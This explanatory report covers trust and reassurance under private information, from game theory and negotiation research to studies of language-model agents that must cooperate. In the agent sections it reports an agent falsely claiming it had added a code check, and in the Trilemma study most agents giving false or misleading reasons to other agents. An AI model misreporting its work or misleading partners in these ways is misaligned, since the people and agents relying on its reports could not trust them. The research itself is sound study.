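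A again thinks B is friendly with probability 0.6. B promises to come to the bed. If A believes the promise and comes, a friendly B gains 2 points (9 instead of 7) and a hostile B gains 3 (10 instead of 7). Both types therefore make the promise, so A's estimate stays at 0.6, as it did when both types carried linen.

Deducting points for promises wouldn't help. If B lost 2.5 points for each promise, only a hostile B would find it worthwhile to make one, so A should take a promise as proof of hostility. To reassure A, a friendly B needs to do something that a hostile B would find less worthwhile.

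Suppose 90% of friendly partners do a certain thing and only 10% of hostile ones do. If A sees B do it, the probability that B is friendly becomes

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

This is above 7/8, so A should go to the bed if it is also about 94% sure that a friendly B will be there. If B doesn't do it, A's estimate falls to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. One friendly partner in ten also doesn't do it, and A will wrongly think that this partner is probably unfriendly.

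What matters is how many times more common the act is among friendly partners than among hostile ones.

| What B does | Friendly partners who do it | Hostile partners who do it | A's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a free promise | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Does a small favour | 95% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Takes a moderate risk | 90% | 10% | 0.93 |
| Takes a large risk | 20% | 2% | 0.94 |

The large risk convinces A slightly more than the moderate one, but four out of five friendly partners won't take it. The result also depends on A's initial belief. If A had put the chance of a friendly B at only 0.3, the moderate risk would have raised it to 0.79, which isn't enough.

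### Kydd's theory of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states can find acts of this kind. His main result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains his model and tests it in a laboratory.

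Two players play two rounds, and each knows only its own type. They play the first round for smaller or larger stakes and see what the other did before playing the second. In the second round of the experiment, a friendly player gets $1 if both cooperate and $0.67 for holding back while the partner cooperates. For a hostile player, these two amounts are reversed. Either type gets $0.33 if both hold back and nothing for cooperating alone.

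Suppose one player in three is friendly, and players expect friendly partners to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones to hold back. Suppose also that in the second round, a friendly player trusts only a partner that cooperated in the first. The table gives each type's expected total over both rounds, in cents.

| First-round stakes, compared with the second | Friendly player cooperates first | Friendly player holds back first | Hostile player cooperates first | Hostile player holds back first |
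|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 62 | 42 | 60 | 44 |
| Equal | 89 | 78 | 78 | 89 |
| Four times | 189 | 211 | 144 | 256 |

When the stakes are small, a hostile player does better by cooperating first and exploiting its partner later, so early cooperation is weak evidence that a player is friendly. When the stakes are large, even a friendly player is too afraid to cooperate. Each type does better by showing what it is only when the stakes are between these extremes. Kydd argued that this middle range exists no matter how little the players trust each other at first, though it is narrower when they trust each other less.

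This guarantee depends on the payoffs. In the experiment, both types gain at most 67 cents from being trusted in the second round. A hostile hospital robot gains 3 points from being trusted, while a friendly one gains only 2. If both robots put the chance of a friendly partner at 0.6, the first job would have to be worth between 0.53 and 0.55 times as much as the second to separate the types. If they put that chance below 7/12, no size of first job would work.

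Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who couldn't send messages. Reassurance worked as Kydd predicted. When the first-round stakes were one fifth, less than 60% of those who cooperated were friendly, compared with nearly 85% when the stakes were double. Friendly pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between. But even with the best stakes and a two-thirds chance of a friendly partner, only 54% of friendly pairs cooperated in the second round. When the chance was one third, 60–80% of them failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes.

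Many players were too pessimistic. In one set of conditions with high trust, cooperating first earned $0.91 on average and holding back earned $0.65, but some friendly players still held back. In conditions that favoured cooperation, friendly players who held back guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. A good signal therefore doesn't help much if the receiver gives it too little weight.

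### Why honest partners hesitate

A reassuring act has to leave a dishonest partner worse off, ideally without penalizing an honest one. A binding commitment can do this. Suppose the hospital takes 4 points from any robot that promises to come to the bed and doesn't. If a robot that means to carry linen makes the promise, it gets at most 4 points if it is friendly and 6 if it is hostile, whereas it would get at least 7 by saying nothing. A robot that keeps its promise loses no points. A hostile robot might also promise and come, since 9 points are better than 6, but A wouldn't mind.

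States rarely have anyone to enforce such a penalty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that most ways of signalling peaceful intentions harm even a state that has them. A government that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour is more exposed to the others. Leaders can stake their reputation at home on a promise, but Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished them less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or not at all. If honest states avoid the more harmful signals, dishonest states only have to copy the less harmful ones.

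A partner that is growing stronger is especially hard to judge. While it is still weak, it has good reason to cooperate whatever its goals, because open hostility might provoke others to stop its rise. Even sincere cooperation may therefore fail to reassure anybody. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little from its cooperation, because a China with incompatible goals would have cooperated too.

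### Fearon's argument about private information

Even when secrecy causes a deadlock, the parties may not disclose what they know, and *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) explains why. War is costly, so under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they can fail to reach one is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

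Suppose two governments dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost the first government 20, so fighting is worth 30 to it. War would cost the second government either 20 or 5, and only the second government knows which, so fighting is worth either 30 or 45 to it. If the second government would accept 30, it has an incentive to claim that it needs 45. The first government knows this and discounts the claim.

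Suppose the first government thinks there is a 20% chance that the second government's claim is true. If it offers 35, it keeps 65 when the claim is false and ends up in a war worth 30 to it when the claim is true, for an average of 58. If it offers 46, it avoids war but keeps only 54, so it offers 35. If the second government was telling the truth, they fight, although both would have preferred an equal split.

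More opportunities to talk wouldn't solve this problem, because the honest government has already said everything a dishonest one would say. In the four disclosure steps of Damm and colleagues, a car can check a report about speed against its own sensors, but not a report about goals. So the information that matters most in a hard case is also the easiest to misstate. Fearon adds that states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain, an obstacle that even complete and honest disclosure wouldn't remove.

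How a party is likely to lie about a conflict depends on the situation. According to Yoder, a party that wants to avoid opposition understates how far its goals conflict with the other's, while a party that is bargaining overstates it. An agent can reasonably give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. For example, an employee who says that her start date doesn't matter gives up something she could have traded for a concession, so her employer has reason to believe her.

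Disclosure can also be partly honest. Farrell and Rabin describe Crawford and Sobel's result that vague statements can be credible when precise ones aren't. Suppose B's errands range evenly in urgency from 0 to 100, and B always wants A to think an errand is 10 points more urgent than it is. If A believed exact figures, B would inflate them. But suppose B can say only "urgent" or "can wait", and uses "urgent" for everything above 30. A then takes "can wait" to mean 15 on average and "urgent" to mean 65. If an errand's urgency is 20, B wants A to think it is 30. Because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, B truthfully says "can wait".

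### Revealing priorities through offers

Negotiators who don't trust each other can also reveal what they want through their offers. In the job example, suppose the employee first asks for ten days of training, a start on 1 May and no weekend shifts, then offers to start on 1 March but still asks for no weekend shifts. The company can infer that she cares more about her weekends than about the date. She risks little, because she gives up the date only if she gets her weekends free. Misleading the company with an offer is also riskier than lying to it, since the company might accept an offer she doesn't want.

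*Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier studies covering 1,728 pairs of negotiators. Pairs who more often made offers covering several issues at once had larger joint gains (a correlation of 0.31), and the correlation was the same after controlling for how openly they shared information. Pairs who made more single-issue offers had smaller joint gains (−0.23).

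A follow-up study looked at 96 Chinese senior managers negotiating the sale of a cartoon series. Managers who trusted people less used multi-issue offers more. Joint gains correlated positively with the number of offers that traded one of the two key issues for the other (0.37). The correlation for other multi-issue offers was weaker (0.16) and could have been chance. Successful pairs usually began with multi-issue offers that suited only one side and moved to real trades near the end.

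In an experiment with 138 Chinese students, Yao and colleagues told some that their partner had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly. They told the others that their partner had sometimes hidden or exaggerated facts, so it was unclear how trustworthy the partner was. Pairs with low trust made more multi-issue offers than pairs with high trust, and their average joint gains were nearly the same (4.65 compared with 4.66).

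The difference in trust was modest, though. Students in the low-trust group had reason to be unsure of their partner, but not to think their partner hostile. The researchers also didn't assign anyone a particular kind of offer to make, so skilled negotiators may have made more of the useful ones. An offer can also show what a partner wants without showing that the partner will keep the agreement. This method suits the employee and the company better than the robots at the bed.

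### False reassurance

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and believe there is no conflict when there is one. People avoid this fairly well when the partner's motive to lie is obvious, but the danger is greater when most partners are honest. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran for comparison, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. The receivers were not fooled, and only about one in ten of them cooperated.

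In a single round, trusting a B that doesn't come costs A seven times as much as doubting a B that does.

Over many rounds, A can lose more by staying suspicious of a friendly partner than by being betrayed once, so a trial at the bed could be worthwhile. This assumes that A notices the betrayal and can stop. A driver who misjudges another and pulls out in front of them may not get a second chance.

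Suppose A meets many partners once each, and 60% are friendly. Friendly partners come to the bed only when A does. The table compares three rules A might follow, without counting any downside of the reassuring act.

| A goes to the bed | A's average points | A hostile partner's average points |
|---|---|---|
| After any promise | 5.4 | 10 |
| Never | 7.0 | 7 |
| Only after the act that 90% of friendly and 10% of hostile partners perform | 7.8 | 7.3 |

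Believing every promise is worse for A than never cooperating at all. It also lets a hostile partner choose when A loses, whereas an agent that misjudges its partners at random is sometimes lucky. If a partner gets 10 points for deceiving A and 9 for playing honestly, more partners may start deceiving A, and A's estimate that 60% are friendly will then be too high.

Any fixed test can fail in the same way once partners know about it. A hostile B that would gain 3 points by deceiving A won't perform an act that loses it 5. But if the next job is worth ten times as much, deceiving A gains B 30 points, so B comes out ahead even after performing the act. A therefore needs stronger evidence before it trusts B with a larger job, even if B has behaved well on every small one.

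## Evidence from AI agents that work together

AI agents that run on language models can now divide up a job, such as writing a program, and discuss it in ordinary language. Researchers can look for false beliefs behind a failure by reading all the agents' messages and, often, their private reasoning. How often false beliefs cause failures is still uncertain. In the most direct estimate, researchers read the records of 50 failed coding jobs and attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations about the partner. This count doesn't show whether correct expectations would have prevented those failures.

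### Why compatible goals make a useful test

Two negotiators may fail to agree because no agreement would satisfy both. Researchers can rule this out by giving agents a task with a solution that satisfies both. The agents then have no actual conflict, so a breakdown must come from false beliefs, poor communication or a lack of skill.

Researchers can test whether a pair of agents fails for lack of skill by giving the whole job to a single agent. Suppose one agent completes 50 of 100 jobs alone, and two agents together complete only 25. The 50 jobs that the single agent failed may have been too hard, but a lack of skill at the job itself probably doesn't explain why the pair failed another 25.

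False beliefs and poor communication are harder to separate, because one often causes the other. If agent A sends a vague message and agent B misreads it, the failure could count as either.

### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent has to add one feature to the same program. Neither can see the other's instructions or code, but they can message each other at any time. In one example, the first agent makes images editable and the second adds backups, and both need to change the code that saves images. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and tests both features, and both agents fail if the merge fails.

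Every task had a joint solution, because the researchers had written a version of each program that contained all its features and passed all the tests. However, in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted when merged.

Such a clash, called a merge conflict, happens when two sets of changes affect the same lines of code and the software can't combine them automatically. For example, if two people each add a different item to the bottom of the same shopping list, merging their versions may cause a merge conflict even though each is happy to buy both items.

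Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as a single agent completed when it had to add both features. MiniMax-M2 had a similar gap. The gap was narrower for two smaller Qwen models, but they also did much worse alone. In another test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. All five models date from 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models.

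Agents used up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but did not significantly increase success for any of them. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines. This prevents overlapping edits, but the agents' features may still not work together. One pair divided up the lines successfully but failed because the agents never discussed what values their code should use.

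When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of tasks ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. This is a correlation, because the agents chose whether to start with a plan, and those that did may also have been more careful in other ways. Easier tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the difference was significant at seven of eight levels of difficulty. To find out whether planning prevents conflicts, researchers would have to randomly assign which pairs start with a plan.

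Pairs that avoided merge conflicts asked fewer questions. They sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for the other pairs. Agents that are already in trouble have more to ask, so this difference doesn't show that asking questions does harm.

### Why coding pairs fail

Khatua and colleagues read the messages and merged code of 50 failed pairs and assigned each failure a main cause.

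| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation about the partner | 42% | B announced where it would add a list of filters, and A wrote its own code as if the list wouldn't exist. |
| Broken commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing. |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. |

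The first cause is the closest to a false belief about what the partner will do. But the researchers inferred it from behaviour, and A may have believed B's message but failed to use it while writing code, just as people sometimes walk out of habit to a shop they know has closed.

A broken commitment can also involve a false belief. When one agent forgot the check, its partner relied on a false report. If every broken commitment misled a partner this way, false beliefs about the partner would have contributed to up to 74% of the failures.

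The sample is only 50, so even if it was selected at random, the true share of wrong expectations could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. The three causes also leave out a lack of programming skill. On the round figures above, a pair fails 75 of 100 tasks, and a single agent would have failed up to 50 of those 75 as well. Correcting an agent's expectations probably wouldn't have been enough in many of those cases, so it could prevent well under 42% of failures.

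Khatua and colleagues suggest that an agent might ignore what its partner has clearly told it because developers train models to doubt claims they can't check. That doubt is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model. But coding partners work on separate copies of the program, so each agent has to rely on claims it can't check. The study doesn't test this hypothesis.

One proposed remedy is for agents to include evidence in their messages, such as the line of code that defines a function's name and inputs. This would show the partner exactly what to expect, though an agent could still paste the line into a message and forget to put it in the program. In some successful runs, one agent described two complete ways to divide the work and asked its partner to choose, and the answer settled what both would do.

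### Two versions of the rules

A false belief about the partner can also look like a disagreement over facts. In the resource game of Yao and colleagues, two agents buy from a common stock for their private projects. The agents' projects have the same names, such as "project_c", but need different resources. In one game, A wrote that project_c needed two units of stone, and B replied that it needed five units of gold and one of wood. Both were right about their own projects, but each assumed its list applied to both of them and thought the other had made a mistake.

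The instructions told each agent that the other party's projects were different. The agents were therefore like the players in a first-level hypergame, who don't suspect that two versions of the game exist. A only had to realise that "project_c" meant something else to B.

Another language model checked all 2,880 rounds for such misunderstandings and three other patterns. A round could show several patterns. The last three columns separate the rounds by outcome.

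| Pattern | All rounds | Best joint result | Worse result | Orders exceeded the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents had incompatible pictures of the task or of each other | 21.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% | 38.8% |
| An agent broke a commitment without warning | 17.1% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| An agent retreated to a less valuable plan to avoid trouble | 32.6% | 11.9% | 66.4% | 32.8% |
| The agents noticed a problem and corrected it | 23.8% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 0.9% |

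Many misunderstandings did no visible harm, as 17.1% of the best rounds contained one. But these figures imply that about 28% of rounds with a misunderstanding ended with orders that exceeded the stock, compared with 12% of the other rounds. Some of the difference may be due to the agents' goals, which were fully compatible in only a third of the games. Each agent wanted to maximise its own points, so even without a misunderstanding, two agents could order too much because they wanted the same things.

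The most common pattern in rounds with a worse result was retreat, in which an agent gives up a better result to avoid the risk of a worse one. In one game, B explained that six units of stone would let it complete a project twice and earn 18 points. A also wanted six, and they settled on five each without comparing the more valuable plans.

Agents sometimes broke commitments without changing their minds. In another game, B proposed to buy eight units of wood and leave two for A, who agreed. When it was time to order, B recalculated its best purchase from scratch and ordered all ten. Its private reasoning didn't mention its proposal. The orders came to twelve units, two more than were in stock, so neither agent got any points.

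When an agent announces that it will buy one resource and then buys another, its partner could easily take this for a lie, much as an agent can mistake noise for hostility. When one agent's partner did this, the agent wrote in its private notes, "They lied to me!" The agent then announced a plan of its own and bought something else. The record doesn't show whether the partner had meant to deceive.

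Agents could often repair a misunderstanding. In one game, B had planned a purchase based on a false belief about A's project. A wrote that there might be "some confusion about project requirements", explained what its project needed and proposed a split that suited both. B accepted, and the pair reached the best joint result. Experience also helped, since the agents earned points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an excessive order.

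Changing the prompt was less reliable. In a test with strongly conflicting goals, agents given the usual instructions reached the best joint result in 20.7% of rounds. This rose to 28.8% when they were told to begin by sharing their project details, and fell to 16.3% when they were told to think about the partner's goals. With only 20 games per prompt, these differences could be chance. But telling an agent to think about its partner doesn't give it new facts about that partner, so it may still guess wrong after thinking carefully.

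Yao and colleagues also tested two other models. When goals were fully compatible, pairs of Qwen 3.6 Plus agents reached the best joint result in 79.2% of rounds, and pairs of MiniMax M2.7 agents did so in 35.8%. Rates for the three models in the main experiment ranged from 43.8% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 86.9% for GPT-5 mini. How well agents work together therefore depends heavily on the model, even when their goals do not conflict.

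### Half a maze each

A maze makes it easier to isolate the effect of working together because both agents share the goal of finding a path from start to finish. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each agent receives a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on every move, but they can describe the maze however they like.

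The researchers also gave a single agent both half-maps. This is a useful comparison because the single agent has to combine the same information as the pair. The score is

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest path through the maze and b is the distance that remains at the last valid position. If the shortest path has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the finish, they score 0.75.

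About half the models solved nearly every maze alone when they had the full map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Almost all did even worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues found that limits on conversation length were unlikely to explain this drop.

In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 misread each other's coordinates because the first gave the row before the column, the second gave the column before the row, and neither explained its system. When the first wrote "(1,2)", it meant row 1, column 2, but the second took it to mean row 2, column 1. The agents could agree on the start at (1,1) and the finish at (5,5) without discovering the problem, because those are the same squares in both systems.

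Stronger models often prevented such mistakes in their first message. OpenAI's o3 explained how it would number the squares, stated where the start was, asked for the missing information and proposed the next steps. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant. When these two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 wrote second, it partly copied its partner's less precise style, which may be one reason for the lower score.

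To test the effect of the opening, the researchers had o3 write the first message and then had a weaker model take over. That single message substantially improved the weaker models' results. When it wrote the message, o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it couldn't have revealed the whole solution. This is better evidence than the correlation between planning and merge conflicts in the coding tasks, because the researchers chose who wrote the opening. It doesn't prove that clearer coordinates alone made the difference, since o3's message also contained a plan.

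The longer two weak models had talked before o3 was brought in, the harder it was for o3 to rescue the attempt, so it seems better to agree on terms before confusion builds up.

More disagreement didn't necessarily mean worse teamwork. Strong models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree, and they argued more about strategy and terms. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move that Grok 3 mini proposed. Grok 3 mini described the squares again and asked whether its partner agreed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised its mistake. If Grok 3 mini had given way, it would have avoided the argument but left its partner's false belief in place.

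### Two agents with the same secret

Agents can also misunderstand each other when their conflict is real. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which personal AI agents divide up work for four employees. Two of the employees, data scientists Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment. But Bob's role ties him to one of the two tasks, which also needs either Alice or Carol. Both women have told colleagues outside the team about Bob, but neither has told the other.

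Alice's agent could reach its goal if Carol took the task with Bob, and Carol's agent could reach its goal if Alice took it. The agents can't both succeed, so the conflict is actual and would remain even if each knew everything about the other.

The main experiment used seven openly available models, and only 16 of its 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. In five of those 16, one agent prioritized its employee's skills and asked for the task with Bob. In the other 65 of the 70 runs, both agents tried to avoid Bob, and one of them gave way in only 11.

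The agents had instructions to keep private matters private, but other agents kept asking for reasons. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, usually about skills or schedules. As a result, Carol's agent could correctly recognize a conflict but mistakenly believe it arose because Alice wanted the other task for her career.

To see whether the agents discovered that they had the same secret, the researchers searched the agents' private reasoning in a separate set of 82 runs with stricter instructions about confidentiality. In 62 of them, either Alice's or Carol's agent considered that the other employee might also want to avoid Bob. This is a minimum, because the search relied on particular wordings and could have missed the idea in the other 20 runs. An agent that considered the idea may not have believed it.

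Discovering the secret wouldn't make the two preferences compatible, but it could lead the agents to look for another solution. In one run of the main experiment, Alice's agent first suggested Carol for the task with Bob. It then guessed that Carol might want to avoid Bob too, stopped pressing her, and offered to take the question to their manager together.

Agents didn't always cooperate, even when they knew for certain that they shared the preference. In other runs, Alice and Carol had already told each other about it. Taraz and colleagues selected 105 of these runs where Alice's agent had read that conversation and then wrote to Carol. In 74, the messages included at least one cooperative gesture, such as a promise not to push the other employee towards Bob. In 26, the agent only pushed. Some agents acknowledged the shared preference in their reasoning but treated protecting their own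 employee as their only duty. A gesture also didn't guarantee a joint plan. In a sample of 32 runs where both agents had read the conversation early enough, the agents ended with a common strategy in 13.

These figures can't show how much the knowledge itself changed, because the 105 runs came from a mixture of different settings.

### Changing only the belief

To measure the effect of a false belief, researchers need to compare two runs that differ only in that belief. In *Where Do You Mean?*, Jian (2026) proposes doing this with simulated robots that see different parts of a scene and talk to each other. A language model generates possible next actions for a robot. A separate program stores the robot's beliefs as probabilities and uses them to choose among those actions, so an experimenter can change a belief without changing the conversation.

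Suppose one robot, the picker, puts an object into a basket, and another, the carrier, takes the basket to its destination. The object falls out before loading is complete. The carrier can't see this, but the picker reports it. The planned experiment would save the situation at this moment and replay it twice:

1. In one replay, the carrier updates its belief in response to the report and then chooses what to do.
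2. In the other, it chooses with its old belief.

Both replays have the same scene, report, available actions and action costs, so any difference in the carrier's choice must come from the belief.

Jian gives a formula for updating a belief after a message:

new belief ∝ old belief × [κL + (1 − κ)U]^α

Here κ is the reliability of the sender, L is how well the message fits the possibility, and U is a neutral value that allows for the message being uninformative. The exponent α gives less weight to evidence that partly repeats what the robot has already heard. The formula covers beliefs about where things are, but a similar calculation works for the basket.

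For example, suppose the carrier is 80% sure that the basket is full. The sender's reliability is 0.9, U is 0.5 and α is 1. L is 0.05 if the basket is full and 0.95 if it is empty. The terms in brackets are then 0.095 and 0.905, and the probability that the basket is full falls to

(0.8 × 0.095) / (0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.905) ≈ 0.30

Suppose also that a delivery is worth 10 points, an empty trip loses 4, and looking into the basket before deciding whether to go loses 1.

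| Carrier's belief that the basket is full | Leave at once | Look first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (old belief) | 7.2 points | 7.0 points | Leave |
| 30% (updated belief) | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | Look |

The carrier should leave without looking only if it is more than 75% sure that the basket is full. A less reliable report might lower its belief from 95% to 80%, and then the two replays would have the same result. The test can therefore also identify false beliefs that don't affect the result.

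In another planned test, the experimenter swaps or erases the robots' private beliefs while keeping the images, messages and proposals fixed. If the robots make the same choices in situations where those beliefs should matter, they aren't using the beliefs.

Jian reports no experimental results yet. The simulated robots followed a fixed script to pick up, load and deliver objects, but the software for beliefs and dialogue had not yet been added. The plan is to use at least 50 matched scenes for each main comparison.

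Such a test is harder with the coding agents, because a language model has no separate list of beliefs that an experimenter could edit. Researchers could stop a failed run just before the mistake and add a correct description of what the partner was doing. But this would change the conversation as well as the belief, and the agent might ignore the description, as some agents ignored what their partners told them. The description could also have side effects. For example, Yao and colleagues' agents stuck more to their first plan once they could see each other's projects.

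Researchers would also have to repeat the failed runs without correcting the agents' beliefs, because language models don't always give the same answer. If 15 of 100 failed runs succeed when the agents retry from the same point, and 40 succeed when they retry with the correct belief, then the correction makes 25 more runs succeed than retrying alone. This would be true even if agents had been wrong about their partners in all 100 runs.
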